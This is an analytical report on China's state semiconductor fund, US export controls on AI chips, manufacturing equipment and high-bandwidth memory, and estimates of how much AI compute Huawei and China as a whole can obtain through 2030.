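# China's Big Fund, US chip export controls and the AI race

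## The Big Fund and the US controls it faces

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the Chinese state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductor companies. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and to the machines and memory needed to make them. Can state investment make up for this lost access?

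The easier version of that question is whether Chinese-made chips can meet China's own demand, which would be self-sufficiency. The harder version is whether Chinese factories can supply as much computing power (compute) as the export controls keep out, which would be an offset. A country could achieve self-sufficiency without an offset if its firms had learned to live with less compute.

### What the Fund is

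The State Council, China's cabinet, proposed a national chip fund in June 2014, and the Fund was established on 26 September that year. It is a government guidance fund, a Chinese type of state investor in which public bodies provide the capital and a management company invests it. The Fund buys equity, mostly minority stakes in chip companies, rather than giving grants, so it can sell stakes that have gained value and reinvest the proceeds. But an investor that has to think about selling has some reason to prefer companies with a ready market over those with a hard technical problem. Sino IC Capital, which the state-owned China Development Bank set up, manages the money, while the Fund's board sets strategy and approves large deals.

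The Ministry of Finance is the largest owner of the original fund with 36.74%, followed by China Development Bank with 22.29% and China Tobacco, the state cigarette monopoly, with 11.14%. Each later phase has its own capital and mix of shareholders. In the third phase, six large state-owned banks committed 114 billion yuan for about a third of the shares.

The Big Fund's first phase began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan to build up chip manufacturing and encourage mergers. The second began in 2019 with 204.1 billion yuan and also covered equipment and materials, although one Chinese brokerage estimated that 75% of its money still went into chip factories. The third began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) and runs until 2039. It officially targets the "neck" links of the supply chain, the inputs that foreign suppliers can choke off, chiefly manufacturing equipment and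 materials. Observers also expected it to back high-bandwidth memory.

The three phases have a combined registered capital of 686.8 billion yuan, or roughly $95 billion. Registered capital is what shareholders have promised to contribute, paid-in capital is what they have transferred, and invested capital is what the Fund has spent on shares. These amounts can differ widely. When the six banks announced their part in phase three, for example, they gave themselves ten years to pay. Money can also pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a chip company. In January 2025, phase three and a Shanghai partner launched a separate AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan of initial capital. Adding that to phase three's 344 billion could count the same money twice.

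Phase three appears to have exceeded its target in committed capital. Press reports put the target at around $40 billion in September 2023 and the expected total at a little over $27 billion in February 2024, but the capital the Fund registered three months later was above both figures. It is much harder to tell whether the Fund fell short in cash, because it has no website and discloses little, so outsiders have to piece its spending together from company registries and stock exchange filings.

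The nearest American counterpart is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for factory subsidies. Phase three of the Fund alone is about as large as the whole American appropriation, and the three phases together are nearly twice as large, though spread over 25 years. These totals omit much of the support on both sides. The American law also created an uncapped tax credit for chip factories, initially 25% of the investment and since raised to 35%, and Chinese firms also receive money from local governments and state banks. The distinction between Chinese equity and American grants has also blurred, since the US government converted its support for Intel into a stake of roughly 10% in 2025.

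### How an AI chip is made and measured

A company such as Nvidia or Huawei first designs an AI chip in specialised software. A foundry, a company that makes chips for others, then prints the design onto a silicon wafer. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects light through a patterned mask. Other machines etch and deposit material, and the cycle repeats many times. The result is a wafer full of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Memory companies separately stack layers of memory into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the logic die data fast enough to keep it busy. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the logic die and the HBM side by side on a shared base. Every one of these inputs is necessary, so a country with plenty of logic dies but no HBM does not have AI chips. It therefore makes sense to examine each input that the controls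 withhold separately.

Chips differ in power, so researchers convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). This is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion, so one H20 is 296 / 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e, and 100,000 of them equal about 15,000 H100s. The unit doesn't account for memory. The H20 moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, so it is better at running trained models than 0.15 suggests.

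US rules use a related score, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 (989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second times 16). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and both chips have the same TPP. Dividing TPP by 15,832 therefore gives H100e for chips that run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the legal thresholds convert the same way.

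| Chip or legal threshold | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Main control threshold since October 2022 | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 1.31 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review since January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.33 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 2.3 |

### Finished chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export rules, issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that calculated just as fast but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a test of performance density,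 which is TPP divided by the area of the die. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 could then need a licence if its performance density was high enough. Nvidia responded with the H20.

US policy has since swung back and forth. In April 2025, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026), the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which in effect halted sales. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that the far stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China in exchange for 25%. JD Supra traces the steps from that announcement to the rule that followed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through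 the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

In January, a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule took effect that moved chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Other advanced chips mostly stayed under the presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H200, is well above the rule's limits. Still, the performance of the most powerful chip a Chinese company could hope to buy legally rose from 0.15 H100e to about 1.3.

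### Beijing's own limits

Chinese companies got few of these chips, largely because of decisions in Beijing. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The first H200s entered the mainland only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

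By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. That figure comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology, despite demand from Chinese tech firms. If the number is right, Chinese policy was blocking 600,000 H100e that US policy had allowed. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under US rules these chips had already reached China.

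China's shortage of compute is partly its own choice, presumably made to keep customers for the domestic chip companies the state is funding. US controls therefore don't explain the whole shortage, and sales of Chinese chips in a market with few imports don't prove that buyers prefer them.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, even though US policy on these sales had not changed. The January rule still allows licences. Nvidia also still sells less advanced chips in China, which brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

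### Equipment and memory

The controls on manufacturing matter more to the Fund than the controls on finished chips because they affect the factories it invests in. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. The manufacturing controls depend mainly on end use, so a supplier needs a licence to send equipment, and often quite ordinary items, to a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips. According to Holland & Knight (2024), that term covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon. It also covers flash memory with 128 or more layers, and ordinary working memory (DRAM) if, for example, each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres.

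US controls on lithography machines depend on allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch government has never let ASML export one to China. Chinese factories have had to use the previous type, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, some of which they can still buy.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), covering stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. The control applies only to HBM sold on its own. Memory already packaged with a logic die falls under the rules for the finished chip, so every H20 or H200 that reaches China brings HBM with it. BIS also added two "foreign direct product" rules, which claim US authority over goods made abroad with US technology. Without them, a Chinese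 buyer could turn to a supplier in a third country. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the growth of its own semiconductor industry, which the Fund exists to promote.

### The rule of November 2026 and the bills in Congress

The newest rule deals with compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

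Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. That is about 758 H100e, a small cluster by frontier AI standards. Linked data centres count as one. Operators who already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Separately, advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

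Strictly, the change is a licence requirement that depends on what the supplier knows, so its effect will depend on how BIS handles applications and what it expects suppliers to find out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls it a prohibition on renting large quantities of chips that China may not buy. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also notes that the rule tightens the checks meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. This part bears more directly on the Fund, because the harder it becomes to have chips made there, the more Chinese designers depend on foundries at home.

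Congress may go further. As of 5 December 2026, three bills were on track to be added to the annual defence bill, but none had become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address remote access. Since BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell, the main effect would be to stop a president from relaxing that policy, as happened with the H200.
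- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act concerns equipment. McGuire describes it as banning exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line, and ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China, a softer term than the outright ban in an earlier version.

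In July, Beijing attacked the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding them to the defence bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed, and McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year. The MATCH Act matters most for the Fund. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, which gives a rough sense of how much foreign lithography equipment Chinese factories are buying while they can.

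## Where state money can and cannot replace foreign technology

The Fund's money has worked best where Chinese companies could still buy foreign machines. It has worked worst in lithography, where they cannot buy the most advanced machines and cannot yet build them. The weakest production step limits how many AI chips China can make.

### Tools and logic wafers

The Fund put 67% of its first phase into chip manufacturing and 17% into chip design, according to TechNode's *China's semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022). It also bought stakes in toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC and in Empyrean, which makes chip-design software, but the new factories still imported most of their equipment. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an estimate that Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment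 that factories in China bought in 2023, and also cites an estimate of 15%.

The Chinese share has grown quickly since then. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts it at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30%. Some of the increase since 2023 may come from different ways of counting, and the gains are probably in tools for older chips. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces that SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses for 28-nanometre production, a process too old to count as advanced under the US rules.

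Lithography is much further behind. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, partly from old ASML parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, doesn't expect China to succeed in making advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

SMIC has had plenty of state money. The Fund's largest second-phase investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). In June 2026 the Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, but it did so through a share swap, which didn't pay for any new machines. SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the Fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49% stake in a Beijing subsidiary (Cao, 2026).

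SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Without EUV, SMIC has to print its finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser, and Epoch expects TSMC's processes to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

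Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because the dies are large. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch's example, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would at the same defect density. The formula gives about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. This higher share of good dies is probably why Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, went from two 665-square-millimetre dies in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950.

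State money can cover the cost of a factory's defective dies, but that subsidy doesn't increase the number of good dies from each wafer. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process at below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, and argued that Chinese chips needed state support to offset the low yield.

Huawei's past sales are also poor evidence of what SMIC can make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

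### Memory

The Fund's second phase owns about 8.73% of CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. The first phase owns 11.97% of YMTC, which makes flash memory, and the second owns 11.38%. CXMT is a commercial success. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) calls it the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier and reports a forecast net profit of 66 to 75 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. That is about a tenth of the combined registered capital of the Fund's three phases.

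CXMT isn't short of money, but it still makes very little HBM. Its HBM3, which Nvidia's H100 used in 2022, was delayed to the second half of 2026 (Wccftech, *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*). By August it was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E and planned to expand in 2027 (The Standard, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). In October only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). In late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the source (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*).

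To make HBM, a factory thins DRAM dies, etches vertical holes through them, fills the holes with metal and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack. The US restricts the machines that fill the holes and some of those that etch them. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

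### Packaging and software

State money can do more in packaging, where Chinese firms have decades of experience. The Fund owns stakes in two of the largest, JCET and Tongfu. Its third phase has bought 18% of a packaging substrate maker and put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for stacking chips and HBM. Foreign suppliers can also still sell most bonding machines to China. Besi, a leading supplier, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

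Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. It wants to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's transistor density rises by only 20%. The remaining gain of about 3.3 times (4 / 1.2) has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. From 2030, Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips. That would make the yield problem worse, because if 12% of large dies work, both dies in a random pair will work only about 1% of the time. Nvidia is expected to stack dies two years earlier, on a much denser process.

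Software is harder to buy. Developers have refined CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, for almost two decades, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch thinks CANN could catch up if demanding customers use it heavily and report what breaks. A policy that pushes AI companies towards Huawei might improve Huawei's software more than an investment would. The Fund's third phase has instead backed smaller AI chip designers such as TsingMicro, which also need software and users of their own.

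### Corruption and missed targets

In July 2022, Chinese authorities began investigating Ding Wenwu, the Fund's former president, and Lu Jun, who had run its management company. The South China Morning Post reported that investigators also looked into a vice-president of that company and a partner at one of the Fund's sub-funds. The Communist Party later expelled Lu. Lu and Ding were still awaiting trial in 2026, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. In the same crackdown, authorities prosecuted Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reports that a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement.

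It is unclear how much the corruption reduced chip production. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%, despite an estimated $150 billion of public funding from all sources. Much of the money did build production capacity. China now has about half of the world's capacity for older types of chips, but its factories could buy the tools to make those.

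The first phase is now selling its holdings. The third phase's focus on chokepoints seems a sensible response to this record, but it came late for the machines China can no longer import.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a model of how these limits combine for Huawei. Epoch treats memory as the bottleneck, so it estimates how many chips each source of memory could support and adds up the estimates. The last column here applies Epoch's conversion method to each row.

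| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

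An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it counts as about 0.51 H100e. The 910C can't run 8-bit operations natively, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds, which gives about 0.76. The rounded total is close to Epoch's own 880,000 H100e.

Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful on average. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

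Half of Huawei's chips in this estimate don't have HBM. The 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the speed of the 950DT. Huawei designed it for the stage when a model processes a prompt, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

The smuggling figures are speculative. Two distributors had unusually high revenue, and Epoch assumed that the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of this HBM went to Huawei. The estimate for Chinese HBM may also be too high. At four stacks per chip, 240,000 chips need almost a million stacks. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume, unless Huawei's unnamed supplier is Chinese.

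McGuire reached similar percentages in December 2025 by multiplying forecast chip numbers by the performance in each company's roadmap. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice McGuire's median assumption, their total computing performance would be only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both rely on the companies' roadmaps, and a long delay at Nvidia would make both inaccurate.

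### With Chinese HBM alone

Stockpiles run out and smuggling is hard to expand, so Epoch also estimates what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In 2026 it could make about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it could make around 1 million, which is still only about 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million.

Epoch splits Nvidia's lead in compute into two factors that multiply together: how much usable HBM each company gets and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte.

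| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

More money can narrow the gap in HBM sooner than the gap in compute per gigabyte. CXMT already has large DRAM factories, so it can switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, buy bonding machines that the controls don't cover and improve its yields with practice. Compute per gigabyte depends on how much logic Huawei can put next to the memory, which is limited by SMIC's lithography. Huawei could design chips with less memory for the same compute, but it would then need more logic wafers, which SMIC might not be able to supply.

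Epoch assumes that Nvidia's 2028 flagship chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, although early reports said a terabyte, because HBM is scarce for everyone. If Nvidia puts more than that in each chip without adding compute, its lead in compute per gigabyte will be less than ninefold.

The gap is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips are relatively strong. On that measure, Huawei's total output would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth may be the better measure for running large models, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer.

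Several assumptions drive these results:

- CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, as the research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts. XMC makes a tenth as much.
- A wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and all of XMC's.
- Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.
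- HBM remains the bottleneck. If logic dies or packaging run short first, Huawei will make even less.

The 1% figure also leaves out chips like the 950PR, whose memory may well be Chinese. Counting them would raise the share for 2026 from 0.5% to about 2%. Huawei has no more chips of this type on its roadmap, but it could change that if HBM stays scarce.

In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch calls this a rough calculation, partly because it had to guess the specifications of Huawei's 2030 chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's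 output.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics of the export controls argue that the controls have created the demand Chinese chipmakers lacked. For decades Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. CSIS's localisation analysis argues that fear of losing foreign supplies, along with government orders, led them to switch. In 2024, for example, Beijing reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the same case for AI chips, arguing that China will get better at making its own if it can't get American ones.

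Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to allow exports and has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire disputes that claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, but he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he isn't neutral either.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 rules. The Fund began eight years earlier and invested in AMEC in 2015. That year's industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools. CSIS's equipment study adds that China came to dominate solar cells without facing export controls, and that research spending at Chinese toolmakers grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. It accepts that US restrictions made Chinese companies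 want domestic tools more, but notes that this demand doesn't by itself enable China to make them.

Both sides are partly right. In 2019, YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared US controls, though no significant ones applied to it yet. The threat of controls clearly had an effect. The critics' best evidence is the rise in the Chinese share of the tool market to 35%, which came after the equipment study. But that evidence mostly concerns older chips, and the controls target advanced ones.

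Chinese companies are taking a larger share of the home market for AI chips. They sold 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards sold there in 2025, or 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia had 55%. Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have about 50% of the market in 2026 and Nvidia 8% (TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI-Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025)). Buyers expect a slower change. In a Bloomberg survey, executives at Chinese companies expected domestic chips to rise from 30% to 46% of their AI chip budgets over the next year, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*.

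A larger domestic share of China's chip supply doesn't necessarily mean more compute. If Chinese factories make one million chips and China imports another million, the domestic share is 50%. If Beijing or Washington then blocks all the imports, the share rises to 100%, but China gets half as many new chips.

Aigazine's *China AI Chip Market* cites a Bernstein forecast that domestic output will overtake demand in 2028, at $91 billion against $88 billion, which would make China self-sufficient in dollar terms. The forecast looks optimistic, because at the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for a 950DT, $91 billion would buy about 4.5 million chips, several times as many as could be made with Chinese HBM in Epoch's model.

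Offsetting the compute lost to the controls is much further away. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026, equivalent to 3 million H100s. That is more than three times the computing power Epoch expects Huawei to produce that year using all its sources of memory. So even if the controls have sped up Chinese production considerably, they still deny China more compute than Huawei can replace for now. The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese toolmakers may have had time to use the business from their new customers to improve their machines.

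### How much of this is the Fund's doing

The Fund is rarely the only state investor in a company. State-linked investors provided more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The money comes through national funds, local funds, state companies and privately managed funds, which often invest in the same businesses. When YMTC began a $2.9 billion expansion in September 2025, investors owned by Hubei province backed it without the Big Fund, DIGITIMES reported. YMTC is also handing control of XMC to a local state investor in Wuhan, according to *Chipmaker YMTC Cedes Control of Foundry Unit Ahead of Mega IPO* (Caixin, 2026).

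Private money matters too. Yicai's *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek's Founder Sign Up* reports that almost 200 funds owned by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, signed up for CXMT's share offering. Employees own Huawei, the company at the centre of Epoch's model, so the Fund helps it mainly through suppliers such as SMIC and CXMT.

Guaranteed demand makes the Fund's effect even harder to isolate. When Beijing tells companies to buy Chinese chips, chipmakers can earn or raise money that they would otherwise have needed from the state. CXMT has also benefited from a worldwide memory shortage that neither the Fund nor the controls on China explain. And since the Fund hopes to resell its shares, it may pick companies that would have grown anyway. Researchers would need to compare the companies it funded with similar ones it turned down, but there are hardly any in an industry with one leading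 foundry and one leading DRAM maker.

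## How much AI compute China has

An estimate of China's total AI compute has to include four sources: chips made in China, foreign chips bought legally, foreign chips smuggled into the country, and chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet (remote access). Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

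### Counting chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria (April 2026), attempts to count all of China's AI chips and estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
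| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimate for legal imports has the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings show roughly how much they sell in China. Nearly half of the legally imported compute comes from 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e. An Ascend 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the Huawei chips in this count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei, so much of the compute counted as domestic may depend on dies from Taiwan.

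Zakaria estimated how much compute China accesses remotely by running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the total. The inputs were the likely sizes of known overseas clusters and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The largest of the known clusters was one that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

ChinaTalk gives the range for the total with 90% confidence. The range's limits are almost exactly the sums of the four channels' lower limits and upper limits, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But this narrower range assumes that the range for each channel is sound, and Zakaria is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

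### Checking the count against demand

In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and calculated how many chips they would need.

1. Running trained models (inference) takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. This covers chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance.
2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 / 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference.
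3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, and 558,000 / 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare results until both had finished, so neither adjusted a number to match the other. But their agreement still proves little, because Corvino's estimate is so uncertain that it would have fit almost any total in Zakaria's range. Corvino chose the 20% after talking with others in the field and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

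The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run, and dividing by 20% allows for them again. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, only the compute in use should be divided by it. Averaged over the year, that is 237,000 H100e for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of Corvino's total.

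Other evidence suggests a much higher figure. A ChinaTalk reader noted that the Chinese government claims the country's AI systems process 140 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. At Corvino's conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, about 30 times the inference estimate. Most of those tokens probably need far less computation than Corvino's rate implies, for example because small models handle them. Without knowing the right rate, we can't infer much from demand about how many chips China has.

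### Estimating smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many smuggled chips left the legal supply chain and how many reached users in China. It covers only chips that physically entered China.

To estimate how much compute was diverted to China, Epoch collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. They total almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about nine-tenths of it from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100e. Allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, cover another 111,000. Epoch reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undetected smuggling, and gets a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

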